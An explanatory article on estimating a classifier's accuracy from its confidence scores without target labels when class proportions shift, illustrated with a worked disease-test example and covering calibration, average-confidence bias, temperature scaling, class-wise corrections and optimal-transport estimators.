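# Estimating a classifier's accuracy from its confidence when class proportions change

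## The problem: measuring accuracy without labels on a changed population

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Its accuracy is the share of inputs that it sorts correctly. Developers measure accuracy by running the classifier on examples whose true classes they already know, but this figure holds for new inputs only if they come from the same population. In practice, they often don't. A hospital may adopt a classifier that another hospital trained, or an epidemic may greatly increase the number of sick patients. The hospital then can't readily tell how accurate the classifier still is.

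Researchers could measure accuracy on the new population with fresh labels, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, note that collecting them is slow and very expensive, especially when the population keeps changing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy without these labels, a task that Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, calls classifier accuracy prediction. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give two medical uses: deciding whether to use a skin-lesion classifier on a new set of patients, and checking whether a model that analyzes MRI scans still works in a local hospital, where the scanning protocol differs and there may be no expert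 to annotate the images.

The task is to estimate the accuracy of a fixed classifier, f, on the target, the distribution on which people now use it. The estimator has f, unlabelled inputs from the target, and labelled examples from the source, the distribution on which developers built and checked f. The labelled examples should not have been used in training.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses p for source probabilities and q for target probabilities. The proportion of class y, also called its prior, is p(y) in the source and q(y) in the target. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs x within class y. If f predicts class ŷ and the true class is y, the number to estimate is q(ŷ = y).

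### A test for a disease

A medical test with two outcomes is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that it reads positive for 60% of sick people and for 2% of healthy people. The figures are invented, but real rapid flu tests come close to them: *Rapid Influenza Diagnostic Tests*, a page for clinicians from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the share of flu cases that such tests detect at 50 to 70%, and the share of people without flu who correctly test negative at 98% or more. In the source population, 10% of people are sick. Out of every 1,000 people, the results then fall out like this:

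| Source, per 1,000 people | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Test negative | 40 | 882 | 922 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells form a confusion matrix, with a column for each true class and a row for each predicted one. Authors write it in two ways. Dividing every cell by 1,000 gives the joint shares p(ŷ, y). Dividing each column by its own total gives p(ŷ|y), the rate at which members of a class receive each prediction. On the diagonal of this second version stand the class-wise accuracies, also known as recall: 0.60 for the sick and 0.98 for the healthy. Overall accuracy is their average, weighted by the class proportions:

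accuracy on the source = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.942

Nearly all of this accuracy comes from correct results for healthy people. A test that was negative for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.90, which is why Li and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the others.

A neural network produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence c(x) on the input x. The average confidence is the mean of c(x) over a set of inputs.

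The disease test has no softmax, but the table supplies the probabilities. Of the 78 people who test positive, 60 are sick, so the right probability for "sick" after a positive result is 60/78, or 0.769. After a negative result the right probability for "healthy" is 882/922, or 0.957. The test together with these two numbers is a classifier with confidences, and its average confidence on the source is

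0.078 × 0.769 + 0.922 × 0.957 = 0.942

which is also its accuracy. The two agree because the probabilities are calibrated.

### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days with a forecast 80% chance of rain. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that gave a 40 to 49% chance, so these forecasts were slightly too low. Checking calibration requires many forecasts.

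Calibration is also different from accuracy. In an example from Moreo, when a perfectly calibrated classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.60, choosing that class is wrong 40% of the time.

The literature uses "calibrated" in several senses and doesn't name them consistently. In the loosest, overall sense, a classifier is calibrated if its average confidence equals its accuracy. According to Li and colleagues, methods that estimate accuracy from confidence usually aim for this by adjusting the confidences until their average matches the accuracy measured on labelled validation data. But errors in the confidences can cancel out. If the disease test had a confidence of 1 after every positive result and 0.937 after every negative one, the average would still be 0.942, even though both confidences would be wrong.

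Top-label calibration takes each level of confidence separately. Among all the inputs on which the classifier has confidence a, it must be right on a share a:

p(ŷ = y | c(x) = a) = a, for every a

Another name for this is confidence calibration; *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms and describes it as the most common form. By contrast, *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) keeps "top-label" for a stricter condition, which holds the predicted class fixed as well: whenever the classifier predicts class j with confidence a, the true class should be j with probability a. The distinction matters even with two classes. Suppose the disease test came with a confidence of 0.942 after every result, positive or negative. At the only level of confidence in use, it would be right 94.2% of the time,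 so it would pass the looser condition. Yet its positive results would be right only 76.9% of the time. (Silva Filho and colleagues describe their definitions of calibration as equivalent for two classes, which is true only if confidence calibration also fixes the predicted class.)

Class-wise calibration covers the probability of every class and not just the largest one. Writing f_j(x) for the probability that f gives to class j, it requires

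p(y = j | f_j(x) = s) = s, for every class j and every s

Li and colleagues use "class-wise" in a more practical sense. They fit separate parameters for each class so that its estimated performance matches its measured performance on validation data. They do this because classifiers trained on classes of unequal size tend to be overconfident about the common classes and underconfident about the rare ones, and a single adjustment for all classes cannot correct both. Multiclass calibration is an even stronger condition that applies to the whole list of probabilities at once. If a flower classifier answers 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, the flowers that get this answer should belong to the three species in those proportions. The disease test, with its values of 0.769 and 0.957, meets all these conditions on the source.

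For estimating accuracy, the looser top-label condition is enough. It equates confidence with the probability of being right at each level, and averaging both sides over all inputs gives

average confidence = accuracy

with no labels needed for the left-hand side. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring classifiers in use, proves the same identity for each predicted class separately. The proof requires calibration on the current inputs, and the paper warns that scores fitted to one period's labelled data need not stay calibrated once the inputs change. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, go further for the case where class proportions change: a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated both before and after.

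### Covariate shift and label shift

How the target differs from the source therefore matters a good deal. The joint distribution of inputs and classes factors in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

and each of the two standard kinds of shift lets the first factor of one product change while the second stays put.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (q(x) ≠ p(x)), but any given input keeps the same probability of belonging to each class (q(y|x) = p(y|x)). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A picture of a cat counts as a cat in either style. Garg and colleagues also require every kind of input in the target to occur in the source, so strictly speaking the training set would need at least a few cartoons.

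Under label shift, the class proportions change, so q(y) differs from p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier built in August from X-rays of patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. In January the same classifier predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. If the cause is an outbreak, there are more cases, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray. The probability of disease given a symptom, however, changes from p(y|x) to a different q(y|x), because a cough is ordinarily weak evidence of pneumonia but can be much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Researchers who specialise in estimating class proportions call label shift "prior probability shift", and González and colleagues list other names, including "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift".

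Label shift has a consequence that is easy to prove and very useful. The prediction ŷ depends on the true class only through the input. If the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, then so do the predictions:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

The accuracy measured for each class on the source therefore still holds on the target, and only the classes' weights in the average change. Under covariate shift, the accuracy for each class may change too.

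### The same test during an outbreak

Now let the disease test move to a clinic in the middle of an outbreak, where half the patients are sick. The test still reads positive for 60% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. (The CDC page lists the detection rate as a "fixed characteristic of a test", which is the label shift assumption in medical language.) True accuracy becomes

accuracy on the target = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79

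Overall accuracy falls because the group that the test classifies poorly has grown from a tenth of the population to half. The test's accuracy within each group has not fallen.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are sick | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Class-wise accuracy, sick | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Class-wise accuracy, healthy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Share of tests that read positive | 0.078 | 0.31 |
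| Share truly sick among positives | 0.769 | 0.968 |
| Share truly healthy among negatives | 0.957 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.79 |

A positive result is now more likely to be correct than the old probability of 0.769 implies, and a negative result is much less likely to be correct than the old 0.957 implies. This is consistent with the CDC's advice that positive flu tests are most reliable, and negative ones least reliable, when flu is widespread.

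Without labels, the clinic's staff can see only one entry in the target column, the 31% of tests that read positive. That figure would also fit a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, as before, but something has raised the false positive rate from 2% to about 28%. Accuracy would then be 0.71. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can recover target accuracy in general without some assumption about the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that collecting more unlabelled inputs does not remove the need for such an assumption.

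The simplest approach is to average the source classifier's confidences over the target inputs without adjusting them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes this as one of the most widely used approaches and warns that it can overstate performance. It does so at the clinic, where the mean stays well above 0.79. A second approach, used by Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023), assumes that the class proportions are unchanged and counts any mismatch between them and the classifier's outputs as error. The remaining option is to re-estimate the proportions from the unlabelled inputs and use them to reweight the class-wise accuracies. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), from Lipton and colleagues, is one way to estimate the new proportions, using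 the classifier's predictions and its source confusion matrix. At the outbreak clinic, a COT-type estimator would assume that 10% of patients are sick, which is false there. BBSE would assume the rates of 60% and 2%, which are true there only because the example stipulates them.

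## Averaging confidence: why it is used and where the bias comes from

Averaging a classifier's confidences takes about one line of code and needs no extra training or labels, because the classifier already produces the confidences. Other methods of estimating accuracy train a second classifier on the target inputs, need labelled data from several further populations, or compare the answers of several models. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on confidence-based methods for this reason, and cites earlier comparisons in which these gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation.

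Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of accuracy if the confidences are calibrated on the inputs that the classifier now receives. The estimates are then right on average over many batches, and they approach the true accuracy as a batch grows. The same assumption yields confidence intervals, because each prediction is then like a coin flip with its own known chance of being correct, and the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution. In experiments with two-class classifiers under covariate shift, the average beat more complicated estimators in many cases, although the ranking depended heavily on the case.

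All of this depends on the classifier being calibrated on the target, which nobody can check without target labels. In the loosest, overall sense, "calibrated" means that average confidence equals accuracy, so saying that the average works when the classifier is calibrated on the target is close to a tautology. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using an estimate of target accuracy to calibrate a network on unlabelled target data. That estimate has to come from a separate method. The paper's method then sorts the inputs into bins by confidence and rescales each bin's source accuracy, because the paper finds that the ratio of target to source accuracy is similar across bins.

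In the disease test, that ratio differs between bins. At the outbreak clinic, positive results are 1.26 times as accurate as they were on the source, and negative results are 0.74 times as accurate. Under label shift, we can calculate exactly how far off the average will be.

### The bias formula

Take all the members of class y. Let m(y) be the classifier's mean confidence on them, and let a(y) be its class-wise accuracy. The gap for the class is

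g(y) = m(y) − a(y)

A positive gap means that the classifier is more confident on members of this class than its record with them justifies. On the source, average confidence is the sum of p(y) m(y) over the classes, and accuracy is the sum of p(y) a(y). If the classifier is calibrated there, even in the loosest, overall sense, the two are equal:

Σ p(y) g(y) = 0

Label shift leaves every gap as it was. Confidence, like the predicted class, is a function of the input alone, so its mean within each class stays the same, just as class-wise accuracy does. Only the weights change, and the bias of the average on the target is

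bias = Σ q(y) g(y) = Σ (q(y) − p(y)) g(y)

The second form subtracts the source sum, which is zero. It shows that the average goes wrong only when the class proportions have moved and the gaps differ between classes. With two classes, one gains exactly the share that the other loses. If p and q are the source and target shares of class 1, the formula reduces to

bias = (q − p) × (g(1) − g(0))

In the disease test, 60% of sick people get a positive result with a confidence of 0.769, and the other 40% get a negative result with a confidence of 0.957. For healthy people the split is 2% and 98%. So

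m(sick) = 0.60 × 0.769 + 0.40 × 0.957 = 0.844

m(healthy) = 0.02 × 0.769 + 0.98 × 0.957 = 0.953

The class-wise accuracies are 0.60 and 0.98, which makes the gaps +0.244 for the sick and −0.027 for the healthy. With the source weights of 0.1 and 0.9 they cancel. At the clinic, where half the patients are sick, average confidence is

0.5 × 0.844 + 0.5 × 0.953 = 0.899

against a true accuracy of 0.79. The formula gives the same bias: 0.4 × 0.2442 + 0.4 × 0.0271 = 0.109. Accuracy fell by 15 points between the source and the clinic, and average confidence fell by only about 4.

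A larger sample does not reduce the bias. With 1,000 patients, a 95% interval of the kind Kivimäki and colleagues derive would run from roughly 0.88 to 0.92. With 100,000 patients, it would be ten times narrower but still centered near 0.899.

### Why perfect calibration on the source does not help

The disease test was calibrated on the source in every sense, even the strictest, but its accuracy estimate is 11 points too high. The results for the 1,000 source patients show how this can happen. Each patient's excess is the test's confidence minus 1 if the result was right, or the confidence itself if it was wrong.

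| Source, per 1,000 people | People | Excess per person | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive (right) | 60 | −0.231 | −13.8 |
| Healthy, positive (wrong) | 18 | +0.769 | +13.8 |
| Healthy, negative (right) | 882 | −0.043 | −38.3 |
| Sick, negative (wrong) | 40 | +0.957 | +38.3 |

Calibration makes the first two rows sum to zero, and likewise the last two. But each pair has one row of sick people and one of healthy people, so adding up by true class instead gives +24.4 for the sick and −24.4 for the healthy. Dividing these totals by the 100 sick people and the 900 healthy people gives the gap of +0.244 for the sick and −0.027 for the healthy.

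Calibration makes the total confidence placed in wrong results equal the total confidence missing from right ones, but this balance depends on the two classes being in their source proportions. An outbreak increases the number of missed cases, each with a confidence of 0.957 in the wrong answer, and reduces the number of healthy people whose results offset them. Better calibration methods or more validation data from the source would only make the balance more exact at the source proportions.

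### When the bias vanishes and when it changes sign

If every class has the same gap, the bias is zero for any target proportions, because the changes q(y) − p(y) add up to zero. If the classifier is calibrated on the source, equal gaps must all be zero. Suppose a different test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and half of its source population was sick. Its confidence is 0.9 after either result, so both gaps are zero and its average confidence matches its accuracy whatever proportion of the target population is sick. This holds even when 10% are sick and a positive result is right only half the time. An estimate of overall accuracy can therefore be exact while the probabilities given to individual patients are badly wrong.

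With three or more classes, unequal gaps can also cancel. Suppose three classes have source shares of 10%, 30% and 60% and gaps of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The weighted sum is zero, as calibration requires. If the shares change to 5%, 40% and 55%, the sum is still zero and average confidence still equals accuracy. If they change to 10%, 40% and 50%, the sum is 0.02 and average confidence is 2 percentage points too high. There is no reason to expect a real population change to produce shares for which the gaps cancel.

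The sign of the bias depends on which classes grow. Suppose the outbreak ends and the disease test moves on to a clinic where only 2% of patients are sick:

true accuracy = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.972

average confidence = 0.02 × 0.844 + 0.98 × 0.953 = 0.951

The average is now 2 points too low. Under label shift from a calibrated source, averaging can err in either direction, although it is known for overestimating accuracy. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* calls it a very optimistic strategy because it amounts to measuring the transport distance from the classifier's outputs to the closest possible set of labels, and cites several studies in which it overestimated performance.

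The error can be much larger when the sick become more common than when they become rarer. They make up 10% of the source, so their share can fall by at most 10 points but can rise by 90. The disease test's average confidence is 2.7 points too low if no one is sick and 24.4 points too high if everyone is. When a classifier does badly on a rare class, the largest errors in the estimate are likely to be overestimates of its accuracy.

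### One temperature, one threshold

Real networks rarely start out calibrated, even on the source. They are usually overconfident, which adds a second term:

bias = Σ p(y) g(y) + Σ (q(y) − p(y)) g(y)

Developers can measure the first term with labelled source data and remove it, usually by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers every confidence without changing the predicted classes. To estimate accuracy, developers can choose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy on the validation data.

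T is a single number, so it can be chosen to satisfy only one equation, the one given by the first term. Raising T lowers the mean confidence on every class without changing any class's accuracy, so all the gaps decrease. In the disease test, one gap is positive and the other negative, so any T that narrows one widens the other.

A temperature of about 1.8 would make the average confidence equal the accuracy at the outbreak clinic. It turns the two gaps into +0.136 and −0.136, which cancel when half the patients are sick. On the source, the same temperature gives an average confidence of 0.833, while the accuracy is 0.942. A clinic with a different share of sick patients would need a different temperature, and nobody could find it without knowing that share or having labels.

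This may bear on a disagreement that Kivimäki and colleagues describe. The inventors of one rival estimator found that the plain average did better without temperature scaling, whereas Garg and colleagues found that calibrating first improved nearly all their estimates. Both results are possible, at least under label shift. If the two terms have the same sign, temperature scaling helps by removing the first. If they have opposite signs, they may have partly cancelled, leaving the raw average close to the truth, and temperature scaling then makes the estimate worse by removing only the first.

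The simple form of the difference-of-confidences method subtracts a constant from every confidence. This shifts all the gaps by the same amount, which cancels in the second term and leaves it unchanged.

Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, replaces each confidence with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. The threshold is set so that the share of source inputs above it equals source accuracy. The same algebra applies, with the share of each class above the threshold in place of its mean confidence. The disease test has only two levels of confidence, so no threshold fits exactly. The best one lies between the two levels, so every negative result counts as right and every positive result as wrong. The resulting estimate is 0.922 on the source, 2 points below the true accuracy, and 0.69 at the clinic, 10 points below. The gap is now zero for the healthy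 and −0.20 for the sick, so the outbreak pushes this estimate further below the true accuracy, whereas it pushed average confidence above it.

### Separate parameters for each class

If the gaps differ between classes, each class can have its own correction. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) does this for each of the methods above. Each class gets its own temperature, constant to subtract, or threshold, and an input uses the one for its predicted class.

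They trained one network on a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. They tested it on 95 kinds of image corruption. They trained a second network to sort skin lesions into seven classes using HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 images, and tested it on 38 artificially altered versions of its validation images and on six collections from other institutions. The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, first with one parameter for all classes and then with one per class.

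| Estimator | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Skin lesions, altered | Skin lesions, other institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncalibrated | 31.3 | 12.3 | 20.1 |
| Temperature | 5.7 → 5.5 | 3.9 → 3.7 | 12.1 → 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.8 → 9.4 | 4.6 → 4.5 | 15.3 → 14.7 |
| Threshold | 4.6 → 2.8 | 3.4 → 3.3 | 7.1 → 5.8 |
| Temperature, then threshold | 5.3 → 2.7 | 4.2 → 4.2 | 7.3 → 5.9 |

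Class-specific parameters helped or made no difference in every cell of the table. The gains are clearest for the threshold methods on CIFAR-10. The 18% improvement that the abstract reports for classification under natural shifts corresponds to the fall from 7.1 to 5.8 in the last column, which the authors mark as not statistically significant.

The last column is also the only one in which class proportions changed, since blurring an image or adding noise does not alter the mix of classes. Ordinary moles make up 67% of HAM10000, but 34% of one of the outside collections and 99% of another. The outside images also came from different institutions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of new proportions from that of new kinds of images.

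A later experiment comes closer. In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues used the unbalanced CIFAR-10 network again but kept only the two rarest classes in the test data. The images were still corrupted, so this was not pure label shift, but results on all ten classes are available for comparison:

| Estimator, one parameter → one per class | All ten classes | Two rarest classes only |
|---|---|---|
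| Average confidence, uncalibrated | 32.6 | 57.0 |
| Temperature | 6.5 → 7.1 | 28.8 → 27.4 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 → 10.9 | 36.1 → 34.1 |
| Threshold | 4.1 → 3.5 | 23.1 → 15.7 |
| Temperature, then threshold | 5.0 → 2.8 | 21.5 → 14.3 |

The paper presents the second column as evidence that class-wise calibration is robust to label shift. Class-wise calibration does reduce the error in that column, by about a third for the threshold methods. But the best method there is still off by 14 points, five times its error on all ten classes, and class-specific temperatures barely improve on a single shared temperature.

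Flühmann and colleagues isolated the effect of class proportions using chest X-rays. Their network detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which appeared in 38% of the test images. From these images they drew sets of 1,000, varying the share of positive cases from 5% to 95% and drawing 50 sets at each level. At 38%, the threshold and difference methods estimated accuracy closely. The estimates became less accurate as the share moved away from 38%, even for the versions with separate corrections for positive and negative predictions. In preliminary tests, they had also tried global and class-wise temperature scaling, but neither brought a conclusive improvement.

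These class-wise methods group inputs by *predicted* class, because the true class of a target input is unknown. The 2022 method fits each temperature so that mean confidence among inputs predicted as class j matches the share of those predictions that are correct on the source. This share is the precision for class j, and the problem is that label shift changes precision, though not recall.

The difference also explains why Li and colleagues describe networks trained on unbalanced data as underconfident about rare classes, even though the gap for the sick, the rare class in the disease test, is strongly positive. They are describing inputs that the network *predicts* to be in a rare class, and a network that seldom predicts a rare class tends to be right when it does. The gap is measured on inputs that *truly* belong to the rare class, many of which the network confidently assigns to a common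 one.

Class-specific temperatures would leave the disease test's estimated accuracy at the clinic at 0.899. The test's confidences of 0.769 and 0.957 already equal the precision of each result on the source, so both fitted temperatures are 1. Li and colleagues (2026) write that their method generally performs best when class ratios match, because its parameters are closely tied to the confusion matrix. They recommend a manual review when the estimated proportions differ substantially from those of the validation data.

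It is possible to choose a score for each predicted class that removes the gaps by true class. In the disease test, let r be the score for a positive result and s the score for a negative one, and require the mean score of each true class to equal its recall:

0.60 r + 0.40 s = 0.60

0.02 r + 0.98 s = 0.98

The solution is r = 0.338 and s = 0.993. At the clinic, where 31% of tests read positive, the average score is 0.31 × 0.338 + 0.69 × 0.993 = 0.79, and on the source it is 0.942. Both equal the true accuracy. A positive result scores only 0.338 although it is usually right in both places, so these scores are not calibrated probabilities. Their average still equals the accuracy for any share of sick patients, as long as the test reads positive for 60% of the sick and 2% of the healthy.

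## Assuming unchanged proportions: optimal-transport estimators

Average confidence is computed from each input separately, so it doesn't reflect how many inputs the classifier puts in each class. Those counts can reveal errors. Suppose a network classifies pictures of ten kinds of object, with equal numbers of each, and labels 40% of the pictures as frogs. Only 10% can be frogs, so at least 30% of all its labels are wrong, no matter how confident it is.

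This argument requires knowing the true class proportions. They are unknown on the target, so COT uses the source proportions instead. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and stated the assumption that the label distribution stays the same, even if objects look different on the target or a camera has deteriorated. A longer paper from the same group, *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, added the theory, a thresholded version called COTT, and many more experiments.

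### Moving softmax outputs onto labels

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material at the lowest total cost. Imagine several heaps of sand, and several holes that together hold exactly as much sand as the heaps contain. A transport plan says how much sand goes from each heap to each hole. The cost of the cheapest plan measures how different the two arrangements are, and mathematicians call it the Wasserstein distance or the earth mover's distance. If P_ij is the amount that goes from heap i to hole j, and C_ij is the cost per unit, then

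distance = minimum of Σ P_ij C_ij

over all plans that empty every heap and exactly fill every hole.

In COT, the softmax output for each of the n target inputs is a heap of size 1/n. Each class is a hole, and its capacity is the share of that class in the source. Complete certainty about class j is a list of probabilities with a 1 for class j and a 0 everywhere else. The cost of moving an output there is the largest difference between matching entries of the two lists. Entry j differs by 1 − f_j(x). The other entries add up to 1 − f_j(x), so none of them can differ by more. The cost is therefore very simple:

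cost of giving input x the label j = 1 − f_j(x)

(Lu and colleagues originally added up all the differences and halved the total, which gives the same number.)

Take four photographs from a population that is half cats and half dogs. The plan must give out two labels of each kind.

| Photograph | Probability of "cat" | Predicted label | Label in the cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Cat | Cat | 0.1 |
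| B | 0.8 | Cat | Cat | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | Cat | Dog | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | Dog | Dog | 0.3 |

The classifier predicts three cats, one too many. The correction with the lowest transport cost is to relabel C, the photograph with the lowest confidence. The average transport cost is 0.30, so COT estimates that 30% of the predictions are wrong.

### Why average confidence is optimistic

If all four photographs could keep their predicted labels, C's cost would be 0.4 instead of 0.6 and the average cost would be 0.25. This equals 1 minus the average confidence, because the cost of giving photograph x its predicted label is 1 − c(x).

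The predicted class has the largest probability, so its label is always the nearest one to the input's softmax output. No transport plan can have a shorter total distance than the one that gives every input its predicted label. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* proves that the error estimate from average confidence is therefore the transport distance from the softmax outputs to the distribution of the classifier's own predictions, which is the nearest of all possible label distributions. Averaging confidence amounts to assuming that the classifier predicts the correct number of inputs in every class.

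COT measures the distance to the source label distribution instead. That can't be nearer than the nearest, which gives the paper's first guarantee:

COT's estimated error ≥ 1 − average confidence

COT's error estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence, whether or not the class proportions have changed or the classifier is calibrated. A higher error estimate is an improvement only where average confidence overestimates accuracy. Where average confidence already underestimates accuracy, as at the clinic with 2% sick patients, COT does no better and may do worse.

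### The procedure, and how much data it needs

To apply COT, developers calibrate the network on labelled source data, usually with temperature scaling. They then run it on n target inputs and draw n labels in the source proportions. A standard solver finds the one-to-one matching of outputs to labels with the lowest total cost, and the average cost of the matched pairs is the estimated error. After calibration, the method needs only the class proportions from the source data.

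In the last step, COTT counts the pairs with high transport costs instead of averaging all the costs. Even on data where a network performs very badly, many of the matched costs are close to zero, and these pull the average down. Developers run the same matching on labelled source data and choose a threshold t so that the share of pairs with a cost of at least t equals the network's known error there. The estimated error on the target is the share of target pairs with a cost of at least t. This applies the idea behind average thresholded confidence to transport costs.

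The time needed to find the best matching grows with the cube of n. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* therefore splits large test sets into random batches of at most 10,000 inputs, each of which takes about 10 seconds, and averages the results. Small samples are a more serious problem. Lu and colleagues found that COT beat thresholded confidence once it had about 1,000 test images, but deteriorated when there were only one or two images per class. They recommend at least 2,000 images, with an average of at least 10 per class.

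Suppose a perfect, fully confident classifier labels 100 photographs drawn at random from 100 equally common classes. The transport plan requires exactly one photograph per class, but a random sample will miss about 37 of the classes and contain several photographs of others. COT then estimates the error at about 37%, although the true error is zero. With an average of 10 photographs per class, the estimate is still about 13%. The effect is smaller for real networks because they are unsure about many inputs, and relabelling those adds little to the transport cost. Averaging over more batches of the same size does not remove the effect, because a chance mismatch can increase the transport cost but never reduce it.

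### Pseudo-label shift and the second guarantee

The frog example at the start of this section illustrates pseudo-label shift, the COT literature's term for the distance between the distributions of predicted and true labels on the target. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each class's predicted and true shares. At the outbreak clinic, 31% of tests are positive and 50% of patients are sick, so the pseudo-label shift is 0.19.

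*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* proves that the true error is never smaller than the pseudo-label shift. Pairing each prediction with the true label of the same input is one possible transport plan, and its cost is the true error. The pseudo-label shift is the minimum cost over all plans, so it can't exceed the true error. At the clinic, the true error is 0.21.

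Average confidence does not reflect this minimum. If a network labels every picture "frog" with a confidence of 1, its average confidence implies an error of zero. With ten equally common classes, COT has to move 90% of the pictures to other labels at a transport cost of 1 each, so it correctly estimates an error of 90%. Networks fail in a similar but milder way when images are blurred or noisy. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* found that the estimation error of average confidence rose steeply with pseudo-label shift, while COT's stayed low even when the shift was very large.

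The paper's second guarantee is that, if the target has the same class proportions as the source,

COT's estimated error ≥ ½ × pseudo-label shift

The predicted label has the highest probability, so any other label has a probability of at most ½. Each input that the plan relabels therefore has a transport cost of at least ½. The plan must relabel a share of the inputs at least as large as the pseudo-label shift, and multiplying that shift by ½ gives the bound. COT can come arbitrarily close to the bound if the network gives slightly more than ½ to the wrong class and slightly less than ½ to the right one on every input that has to move, and is certain about the rest.

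This keeps the estimate from falling close to zero when the predicted class mix is visibly wrong, but it does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true error. For example, if a population has equal numbers of cats and dogs, a network that confidently calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat has no pseudo-label shift. COT estimates its error at zero, even though every prediction is wrong.

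The factor of ½ is also weaker than it needs to be. If class proportions are unchanged, the true error is at least the full pseudo-label shift, which anyone can compute by comparing the predicted shares with the source shares. It would be reasonable to report the larger of COT's estimate and the pseudo-label shift.

### COT on the disease test

With two classes, COT has a simple formula. Moving an input with confidence c from its predicted class to the other one raises its cost from 1 − c to c, an increase of 2c − 1. So

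COT's estimated error = (1 − average confidence) + (share relabelled) × (2c − 1)

where c is the mean confidence of the relabelled inputs. The share relabelled is the difference between the share that the classifier predicts for a class and the share that the plan assumes. The disease test has a confidence of 0.769 after a positive result and 0.957 after a negative one.

| | Source | Clinic, source proportions | Clinic, true proportions |
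|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sick people in the plan | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of tests that read positive | 0.078 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Results relabelled | 0.022, negative | 0.21, positive | 0.19, negative |
| Error from average confidence | 0.058 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Cost added by relabelling | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.174 |
| COT's estimated error | 0.078 | 0.215 | 0.275 |
| True error | 0.058 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

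COT overestimates the error by 2 points even on the source, where the test is calibrated and the class proportions are correct by definition. This happens because the test is positive for only 7.8% of people, while 10% are sick. Lu and colleagues write that the classifier must be calibrated for COT to give unbiased estimates. It must also predict each class as often as it occurs, which a classifier that rarely predicts a rare class does not do.

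At the clinic, COT with the source proportions gives 0.215, almost equal to the true error of 0.210, but the match is a coincidence. The plan allows for only 10% sick patients, so it counts the surplus positive results, 21% of all patients, as false positives. In reality, only 1% of patients have false positive results, and another 20% are sick people whom the test missed.

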